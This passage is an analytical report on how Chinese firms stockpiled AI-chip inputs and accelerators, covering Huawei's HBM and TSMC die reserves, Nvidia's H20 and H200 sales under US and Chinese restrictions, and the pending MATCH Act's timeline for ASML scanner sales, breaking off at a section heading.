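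## Memory and processor dies stored for Huawei's AI chips, 2024

A reserve of chip components is easier to estimate than a reserve of machines, because every accelerator of a given model uses the same number of each part. Huawei's Ascend 910B has one processor die and its successor, the 910C, has two. These numbers follow from SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, which calculates that 2.9 million dies would make 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. The 910B has 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the 910C has 128, according to Epoch AI. Huawei mostly used 16-gigabyte stacks, so a 910B needs four and a 910C eight.

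Before losses in packaging, the number of accelerators Huawei can make is

the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per chip) and (stacks ÷ stacks per chip).

Huawei's AI chips need both processor dies and memory, so extra stock of one doesn't raise output once the other runs out. Both chip models need four memory stacks per die, so Huawei would need 11.6 million stacks to use 2.9 million dies.

### Buying from early 2024

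Chinese companies began buying more HBM early in 2024, and by August the buyers included Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and some satellite manufacturers. One source told Yang and colleagues at Reuters that these purchases had helped China account for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. Huawei was already using Samsung's HBM2E, the type most buyers wanted, in its Ascend chips.

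Samsung was almost the only company that could supply Huawei with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023, and SK Hynix had sold all the HBM it could make in 2024. Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to win orders for Western accelerators, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed public estimate of Huawei's reserves.

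Chinese buyers had about four months between the first press reports in late July and the rule of 2 December, and about five months before sellers had to comply on 31 December. They could not have counted on that much time, because Yang and colleagues had expected the rule in August.

In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says there were nine months of warning, which would put the first signs in about March. His estimate fits the timing of the purchases better than the press reports do. In February, the Chinese memory maker CXMT had reportedly already begun buying equipment to make its own HBM, shortly after American commentators suggested HBM as a logical next target, according to CSIS. Earlier American rules had restricted AI processors but left their memory largely unrestricted, so buyers could guess what might come next without a leak.

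### What the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because China's own AI chips relied on imported memory. The rule requires a licence for stacks with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area. All the HBM then in production exceeded this limit. BIS chose bandwidth per area instead of total bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using a larger number of smaller stacks.

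BIS would normally refuse a licence to a company headquartered in China. CSIS says that Chinese firms could still buy HBM2, which dates from 2016, under strict conditions, but not for AI chips. Patel and colleagues describe the rule as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E, but CSIS understands it to cover HBM2E as well, and CSIS's reading fits the rule's text better.

The rule applied only to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer packaged a stack with a processor, the limits for finished chips applied instead, so Nvidia could keep selling its H20 accelerator in China even though it contained a newer type of HBM than the Ascend chips did.

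Huawei legally lost access to this memory in August 2020, when BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips of any design. Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung sold the HBM to other Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. The December rule closed this route by barring those customers from buying it too.

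### Thirteen million stacks

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Samsung had sold 11.4 million stacks directly to China, and that other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. They say 7 million of Samsung's stacks arrived in the month between the announcement and the compliance date.

The 7 million stacks shipped in those 29 days contain 56 million memory dies, eight per stack. If a wafer holds about 550 such dies, Samsung would have needed about 100,000 wafers, even if every die worked. It could not have started them after the announcement, because making and stacking the memory takes months. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator. Most of the stacks shipped in December must have been in production or in storage by the autumn.

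The date is also uncertain. Patel and colleagues add that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter", so the 7 million may cover October to December and not just the last four weeks. Either way, Samsung had months of warning in which to make the memory and could ship whatever was left during the compliance period.

If 7 million stacks did arrive during the four-week compliance period, Huawei would have gained enough HBM for 560,000 910Cs, nearly as many as it made in 2025. This estimate uses Epoch AI's assumptions that Huawei received 80% of the foreign HBM and that 80% of its accelerators survive packaging.

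Epoch AI also starts from 13 million stacks, but it appears to have taken that figure from SemiAnalysis, so this is not independent confirmation. Elsewhere, Epoch AI more cautiously puts the stockpile at over 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips.

Even the lower figure is far more than Huawei could have used in 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascend chips that year, most of them 910Bs. With four stacks per chip and a fifth lost in packaging, these would have needed about 2.5 million stacks. Most of this HBM was clearly a reserve, whereas buyers of Nvidia's A800 and H800 may have been meeting current demand.

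### The dies from TSMC

Huawei also had a large stock of TSMC-made processor dies, obtained through an intermediary in violation of American export controls. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. The analyst Lennart Heim estimates about 3 million, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

The dies were cheap compared with the products they went into. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million, or about $170 per die. The two dies in a 910C board would have cost about $340, while the board sold for about CNY 90,000 ($13,000) at the start of 2026. Storing dies for a year or two therefore tied up little money, unless Huawei couldn't get the memory needed to use them.

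The US government ended this supply in early November 2024, when it ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips for AI applications to China, according to CSIS. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that companies must make before selling advanced chips. Huawei had no buying window in the usual sense, because it had no right to the dies and could not have known when the supply would end. It presumably took as many dies as it could while the supply lasted.

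The two reserves turned out to be fairly well matched.

| | TSMC dies | Foreign HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Total reaching China | 2.9 million, for Huawei | 13 million |
| Huawei's estimated share | 2.9 million | 10.4 million |
| Needed for one 910B | 1 | 4 |
| Needed for one 910C | 2 | 8 |
| 910Cs possible from Huawei's share, before packaging losses | 1.45 million | 1.3 million |

Huawei had slightly too little memory for its TSMC dies. Any dies that SMIC added would make the shortage of memory worse.

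### How much of 2025's output came from the reserves

Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. They rejected a reported figure of 200,000 as much too low. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 is 800,000.

Huawei's sales support the higher figures. It earned about $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. At $13,000 per 910C board, that would be about 577,000 boards, or more if Huawei sold many of a cheaper model. If Huawei had sold only 200,000 chips, the average price would have been $37,500, nearly three times the price of a 910C board.

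According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei relied on the TSMC dies through 2024 and 2025, and its output would have been much lower without them. If the chips other than 910Cs had one die each, output in the two years would have used about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million with a fifth lost in packaging. TSMC's dies could have supplied all of it. A teardown cited by Epoch AI also found TSMC dies in a 910C, along with Korean memory.

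But nobody has published a breakdown of the 2025 chips by foundry, and Patel and colleagues give conflicting figures for SMIC. In one place they expect SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which would have covered the whole year's output without TSMC. In another they say that Huawei could have made only 1.175 million Ascends with unlimited memory, apparently counting dies from both foundries. Most of the 2025 accelerators plausibly contained TSMC dies, but this is inferred from the size of the stock.

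### What was left for 2026

Epoch AI estimates the remaining memory by subtracting what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025 from its share of the stockpile.

| | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign HBM in China before the controls | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs | 1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs | 6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining memory would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. This estimate assumes that Huawei received 80% of the memory, based on its share of Chinese AI chip production. If it received 70%, the remaining stock would be enough for only 150,000.

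Patel and colleagues expected Chinese firms to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Their production figures are higher than Epoch AI's, especially for 2024. If all the chips they counted used memory from the stockpile, Huawei would have had about 0.6 million stacks left at the start of 2026, enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many of the 2024 chips used memory that Huawei had bought earlier.

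The TSMC dies probably lasted somewhat longer. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected them to run out by about June 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up both reserves during 2026, but Huawei has not said how much of either remains.

Huawei seems to have designed its new chips for when its stored memory and processor dies run out. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 in the 910C. Defects ruin a smaller share of small dies, which matters more at SMIC than at TSMC. The first version of the 950 that Huawei released also seems not to use HBM.

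### More chips, but not more memory

Patel and colleagues expected production of Ascend chips to fall to about 300,000 in 2026 unless Huawei obtained smuggled HBM. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, almost twice as many as in 2025.

| Model | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | What remains of the stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
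| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese firm XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The forecast was wrong about the total but may have been close on Chinese memory. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI's figure for accelerators with Chinese HBM is 240,000. Counting those that use stockpiled or smuggled memory, Huawei would make about 750,000 accelerators with HBM, slightly fewer than in 2025, so all the growth in its accelerator output would come from the 950PR.

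Huawei built the 950PR to process users' prompts. This requires many calculations for each byte the chip reads, so slow memory is less of a problem than when the model is generating its answer. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth. Huawei has avoided part of the shortage by making a more specialised chip.

Sources disagree about whether the 950PR has HBM. Huawei describes its memory as a proprietary form of HBM, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* says that a card built on the chip has 112 gigabytes of it. Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph that the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Epoch AI's view seems more likely, because 750,000 cards with 112 gigabytes each would need the equivalent of more than 5 million 16-gigabyte stacks, far more than any estimate of Chinese HBM production.

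The old stockpile of memory stacks is of no use for the 950DT, Huawei's most advanced model. The version Epoch AI expects in 2026 takes four 24-gigabyte stacks, but most of the stored stacks hold only 16 gigabytes. They are also too slow. Huawei can use them only if it keeps making the 910C, which also requires suitable processor dies.

About 150,000 of the chips in Epoch AI's figure for the 910C depend on its estimate of HBM smuggled in 2025, which it calls highly speculative. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used the smuggled memory that year and saved an equivalent amount of the stockpile for 2026.

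### CXMT's own HBM

By August 2026, CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, which is much more advanced than the stockpiled HBM2E, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. It has sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. Tom's Hardware reported in November that 20% to 30% of the stacks were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and that they performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, in tests. CXMT planned limited production by the end of the year and an expansion in 2027.

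CXMT could not yet mass-produce HBM profitably, according to Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies, quoted in The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* XMC has been building a small HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that the line is in production.

Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM looks optimistic for 2026, because those chips would need nearly a million working HBM stacks, mostly from a company that was still preparing for limited production in November.

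CXMT also stockpiled in 2024, buying chipmaking tools. It expected the US government to put it on the Entity List that December and bought several years' worth of equipment, according to Patel and colleagues. BIS left it off the list. Huawei's reserve of foreign HBM then gave CXMT at least another year to develop its own while Ascend production continued, but CXMT was still not ready when the reserve ran low.

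Judging by 2026 prices, memory seems to have become scarce. By September a 910C board cost more than CNY 110,000, up from about 90,000 at the start of the year, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. The quoted price of the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than CNY 250,000. Chinese chipmakers were increasingly buying high-bandwidth memory on the grey market, where it typically cost several times what buyers elsewhere paid. But the shortage was worldwide and demand for Chinese accelerators was rising quickly, so the higher prices do not prove that Huawei had run out of its own stock.

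### Output and Huawei's plans

In 2025 Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Particle.news. Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000 910Cs is well below the planned 600,000, although Huawei had meanwhile moved much of its production to the 950.

As of mid-2026, Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips that year, twice as many as in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Chinese by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. The plan included about 750,000 Ascend 950s, far fewer than customers wanted.

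The newspaper's total matches Epoch AI's, but Epoch AI expects almost 1.1 million of the chips to be Ascend 950s, counting both versions. If Huawei makes only 750,000 of them, the other 750,000 chips must be older models or different products. If those were all 910Cs, they would need 6 million memory stacks, more than twice what Epoch AI thinks was left in the stockpile. Huawei may therefore have had a larger stockpile or more smuggled memory than Epoch AI assumes, or the newspaper's sources may have been counting chips differently.

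Shipping twice as many chips would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that the 1.5 million Ascends would match the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship in 2026. In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

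Experts disagree about whether memory or processor dies now limit Huawei more. Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC would have ample capacity by the end of 2025, and that with enough HBM Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that the most serious shortage from 2026 to 2028 would be of advanced manufacturing capacity, according to 聯合新聞網. The two sides start from different estimates of that capacity. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC alone to have capacity for at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, while the Wall Street Journal put China's total production at about 30,000 a month that year.

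Both could be right about different chips. The 950PR can use memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities, so its output probably depends mainly on how many good dies SMIC can produce. Huawei still needs HBM for the 910C and the 950DT, and without it, more dies from SMIC would not increase their output.

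## Nvidia's H20 in 2025, and Beijing's limits on buying

When the October 2023 rule ended sales of the A800 and H800, Nvidia designed another accelerator for China, the H20, and launched it in the first half of 2024. The rule's main test was arithmetic speed, and Mobile World Live quotes an estimate that the H20 is about 14% as fast as the H100 by that measure. The H100 scores almost 16,000 on the rule's scale, so the H20 would score about 2,200, less than half the limit of 4,800.

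Nvidia had slowed the A800's connections, but the 2023 rule no longer limited connection speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast connections and fast memory. This suits inference, the running of a trained model to answer users, because a model has to read large amounts of data from memory for every word it generates. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies still trained their models on the H100s and H800s they had bought earlier.

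### Orders worth $16 billion

Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, The Information reported that April, citing two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. Other news services repeated the figure but gave different motives. The Standard, which carried Reuters' version, pointed to demand for DeepSeek's models. MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips in First 3 Months* (2025) said the companies wanted to buy the chips before a possible American ban.

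DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, the same month the press first reported a possible restriction on the H20. The timing of the orders therefore doesn't show which of the two prompted them.

The requested delivery dates suggest stockpiling. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia for about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, as soon as possible and ideally by the end of May, according to Nikkei Asia. They had begun preparing in 2024, before DeepSeek's success, for a possible restriction. A company that only wanted to serve more users would have had little reason to take a year's worth of chips at once, since it would also need buildings and electricity for them.

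Tencent also needed much more computing power because it began adding DeepSeek's model to its app WeChat in February. An executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that every major company had been stockpiling H20s because the chip was still legal and performed well. Companies probably hurried to buy because they feared a ban, though DeepSeek accounts for much of the quantity they bought. Being more certain would require knowing how many H20s went straight into data centres, but the three companies did not respond to Nikkei Asia's questions.

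### The letter of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The same day, OPB (2025) carried a report that the Trump administration had backed away from restricting the chip. Data Center Dynamics noted that such reports had followed a dinner that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed it the next day.

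The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's (2025) filing. The government thus restricted the features that the 2023 rule had left unrestricted. It told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

Nvidia got no grace period. It first estimated the cost at up to $5.5 billion, for H20 stock, purchase commitments and related reserves. In its results on 28 May, Nvidia (2025) reported a final charge of $4.5 billion. It saved about $1 billion by reusing some materials, according to Fortune (2025).

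Finished H20s were hard to sell outside China. Matthew Bryson of the investment firm Wedbush Securities told Fortune that customers there would choose a better chip, and that heavily discounted H20s could take sales from Nvidia's other products. However, Nvidia sold about $650 million of them outside China in the following quarter, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge, according to Nvidia (2025).

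| H20s in early 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ordered, January to March | At least $16 billion |
| Rush orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | More than $12 billion, for about 1 million chips |
| Sold from 27 January until the licence requirement | $4.6 billion |
| Further sales Nvidia could not make by 27 April | $2.5 billion |
| Stock and commitments written off, at cost | $4.5 billion (first estimate: up to $5.5 billion) |

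The $2.5 billion figure comes from a company statement quoted by TipRanks (2025). Sales before the cut-off equaled less than a third of the reported orders, although the periods do not match exactly and some of the chips may have filled orders from 2024.

The write-off suggests that Nvidia had enough chips and parts, in stock or on order, to fill most of the undelivered orders, which were worth about $11 billion. If an H20 cost Nvidia half its selling price, $4.5 billion of stock and parts would have become $9 billion of chips. At Nvidia's average margin that quarter, the figure would be almost $16 billion. A four-month grace period, like the one Huawei and TSMC had in 2020, might have let Nvidia ship a large share of those orders.

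Orders also exaggerated the growth in Chinese purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* counted the $16 billion of orders as purchases. Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong had been $17.1 billion in the previous financial year, or an average of $4.3 billion a quarter. Even without the restriction, H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April would have been only $7.1 billion. That would still have been an increase of at least two-thirds, because the $4.3 billion covers all of Nvidia's products.

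### Washington reopens sales

The US government began reviewing licences for the H20 in late July 2025. By late August it had granted some, but Nvidia had not shipped any chips under them, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Huang had agreed to give the government 15% of revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

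Paoli (2025) reported in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell* that Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July. The licence requirement is enough to explain that quarter but not the next, when Nvidia had licences and still sold only about $50 million of H20s. The large orders it had hoped for never came, because of geopolitical problems and stronger competition in China, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's November earnings call.

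In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). The formal rule followed in January 2026. It capped shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States, and required an independent US laboratory to test the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, each chip had to travel to China through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff on arrival.

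By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters reporting cited in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, the orders were worth some $54 billion.

### Beijing limits imports

Chinese officials had not agreed to let H200s in. In December 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The agencies asked how many H200s the companies wanted and what for, and considered import limits tied to purchases of Chinese accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Nvidia hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026, but one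 Reuters source said the whole plan depended on government approval.

By July 2026 Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The total might be less than 200,000, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. In an August filing, Nvidia said the Chinese government had "restricted" sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). That month Nvidia (2026) left Chinese revenue from AI processors out of its forecast for the next quarter.

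Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China in that quarter, which ended on 25 October, were $2.4 billion, or about 2% of its revenue. The figure covers all licensed data-centre products in the Hopper family, which includes the H200. If all the sales were H200s at $27,000 each, they would amount to fewer than 90,000 chips.

The Reuters article carried by CNA reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in recent months, and small numbers had arrived through intermediaries. At $27,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them in that quarter's Chinese sales. It is unclear who owned them.

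| H200s for China | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordered by the end of 2025 | More than 2 million |
| Nvidia's stock at that time | About 700,000 |
| Chinese approvals expected in July 2026 | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Received by each of several large companies | About 10,000 |

For comparison, Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output of AI chips to match 880,000 H100s. The H200 and H100 have about the same arithmetic speed, so the chips in Hong Kong would add about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's production for the year.

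### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

Beijing's limits may not have been the immediate cause. Huang had resigned five days earlier during a board investigation, and Washington was closely scrutinizing Nvidia's dealings with China. Dilin Wu of the brokerage Pepperstone said that Nvidia appeared to be trying to reassure regulators, according to CBS News. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and he again argued for selling to China in remarks to Congress on 1 December.

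Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip Nvidia could sell to Chinese buyers, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. In early December 2026, Washington was therefore still willing to license H200 sales, but Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale and Nvidia had given no sign that it would resume shipments.

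### Do Chinese firms buy all they can?

The number of chips Washington allows is a poor guide to how many will reach China, because Chinese firms can't import what Beijing won't approve. Their orders for the H200, like their purchases of HBM in 2024, suggest that they buy every restricted product they can get. The price of the H200s that got through also fits that pattern. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than CNY 6 million ($900,000) for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier.

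The weak H20 sales of autumn 2025 are harder to explain. Nikkei Asia's figures for the rush orders imply a price of about $12,000 per chip, so the $4.6 billion of H20s sold before the ban would be about 380,000 chips. Even if the three largest buyers received all of them, they would have had less than five months' supply. They should have wanted more when licences became available, yet Nvidia's sales in the next full quarter were equivalent to only about 4,000 chips at that price.

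Official discouragement probably explains part of this, but buyers may also have been waiting. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nvidia*, Chinese technology companies at first showed little interest in Nvidia's weaker chips because they hoped Washington would relax its rules. If so, they were holding off in the hope of a better chip instead of stockpiling ahead of a ban. In December 2025, those who had waited for the H200 seemed to have been right.

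By October 2026 that hope had faded. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered, mainly for inference, more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that American rules still allowed. The orders were worth more than $35 billion at list price. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reported that Nvidia had told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. As with ASML's scanners, the shortage may have inflated the orders, so they show strong interest but not how many cards the companies would pay for.

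Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them. Leading Chinese AI developers had gained access abroad to Grace Blackwell chips, which they cannot legally import, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*. Beijing's import limits may therefore have hurt them less than one might infer from the number of chips in Hong Kong. That could change, because on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to supply data centres in any country if they provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the capacity of 750 H100s or H200s, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026).

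### Why Beijing held back

Chinese officials have not given a full public explanation of the limits, so their motives have to be inferred from what they did.

The simplest explanation for the limits is that Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused the H200 to develop its own industry. The terms reported in July support this view. Officials allowed some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserved inference for domestic suppliers as far as possible. In December, they had considered setting a ratio of Chinese to American chips, which would have had a similar purpose.

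A difficulty with this explanation is that Huawei could not make enough accelerators in 2026 to meet demand, so more H200s would not necessarily have reduced its sales that year. Officials may have been thinking further ahead, since developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips are harder to win over later. Huang himself argues for selling to China on the grounds that it makes Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

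One possible security concern is that the chips might contain hidden functions. On 31 July 2025, just as Washington was reopening sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Chinese media have also reported from time to time that the government told state bodies to avoid Nvidia's chips on security grounds, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025). But officials probably did not seriously believe that the chips were compromised, since they let several of the country's largest internet companies install 10,000 H200s each to train their models.

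The other concern is that Washington could cut off the supply again. Chinese officials had good reason to worry about this after the US government stopped H20 sales in a single day in April 2025. Fear of a cutoff fits the import limits better than fear of hidden functions does, because a company can use a small number of foreign chips without depending on them. It is also a reason for the government to support domestic chipmakers, so the two motives are hard to separate.

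Beijing may also have held back approvals as a bargaining tactic. Buying the H200 eagerly would have confirmed that American controls were hurting China and given Washington less reason to offer anything better. Nvidia had been asking the US government for permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, and Trump's decision on the H200 followed a summit with Xi Jinping.

The evidence for this is circumstantial, however. The Trump administration never granted the Blackwell request, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and Beijing kept its limits anyway. Beijing also had stronger means of pressure. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes Beijing's options as controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, which American manufacturers need, and does not mention the H200. Refusing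 chips its own companies badly wanted would have been a damaging way to gain influence over Washington, unless Beijing already wanted to limit them for other reasons.

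## The MATCH Act and the scanners already in China, 2025 to 2026

In 2026, Chinese chipmakers could still buy ASML's NXT:1980i scanner if the Dutch government granted a licence, which it often did. On 2 April 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) in both chambers to end those sales. Michael Baumgartner leads the sponsors in the House and Pete Ricketts leads those in the Senate, according to FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill.

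The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill later that month by 36 votes to 8. The bill then made little progress until the autumn, when its sponsors tried to attach it to the annual defence bill.

### What the bill would change

Under existing rules, whether a Chinese company can buy an NXT:1980i depends largely on which factory will use it. The MATCH Act would ban sales of all immersion DUV scanners to anyone in China, including factories that make only older chips, according to Rep. Baumgartner's office (*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). The original bill also covered cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures, but Tom's Hardware reported that an amendment removed them.

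The bill also names SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It would restrict spare parts, technical support and servicing, as well as new equipment, for all their factories, subsidiaries and affiliates. BIS now decides case by case which affiliates to list, and it can grant licences. Under the bill, a subsidiary that SMIC set up next year would automatically face the same restrictions.

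The versions of the bill differ on servicing. The original House bill, in the text published by the US Congress, calls for allies to require licences for servicing at these factories and to refuse them. The Senate's defence-bill version would also refuse licences for repairs, software updates and other technical services, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). But a House amendment from June (US House of Representatives, 2026) requires a licence for servicing and applies a presumption of denial only to exports, so a Dutch or American official could let ASML keep repairing a scanner.

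The American government would first have to list the equipment and factories the law covers. The original Senate bill allows 60 days for this, while the text before the House committee in April allows 90. Meanwhile, American officials would ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt controls with the same practical effect. If a country did not, BIS would extend the foreign direct product rule to its machines.

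The Senate version gives allies 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. The House version allows 240 days, the same maximum, and does not let officials use its waiver to accept weaker allied rules, according to Amuse on X. The Senate version seems to leave the administration more discretion, because BIS would not have to act until officials certified that the ally had not matched the controls, that diplomatic options had been exhausted and that further delay would harm national security.

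Eastland reported on 4 December that the MATCH Act had changed little in the negotiations over the defence bill and that Congress might publish the final text within days. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it. The agreement of 3 December made the MATCH Act likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. It did not guarantee this, however, because Nvidia and the White House had got a different chip bill removed from the defence package a year earlier.

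### How long buyers would have

If the president signed the bill on 15 December 2026, the American restrictions could reach ASML's sales in May 2027 at the earliest.

| Step | Date | Days since introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction of the bill | 2 April 2026 | 0 |
| Enactment (assumed) | 15 December 2026 | 257 |
| End of the 150 days for allies | 14 May 2027 | 407 |
| End of the 90-day extension, or of the House's 240 days | 12 August 2027 | 497 |

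The buying window would therefore last 13 to 16 months, compared with about 11 months for ASML's most advanced immersion scanners in 2023. It could be longer if BIS needed more time to write its rules, or shorter if the Dutch government agreed to restrict sales before the deadline.

Even 16 months may be too short to order and receive a new scanner. With the 18-month lead time of 2023, a scanner ordered on the day the bill was introduced would arrive in October 2027. ASML is unlikely to be much faster now, because it expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in both 2027 and 2028, according to *ASML Aktie*, from the German investor site Aktiencheck. The window therefore mainly helps firms that had already ordered scanners or that want things ASML can deliver sooner, such as spare parts.

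### The 343 scanners

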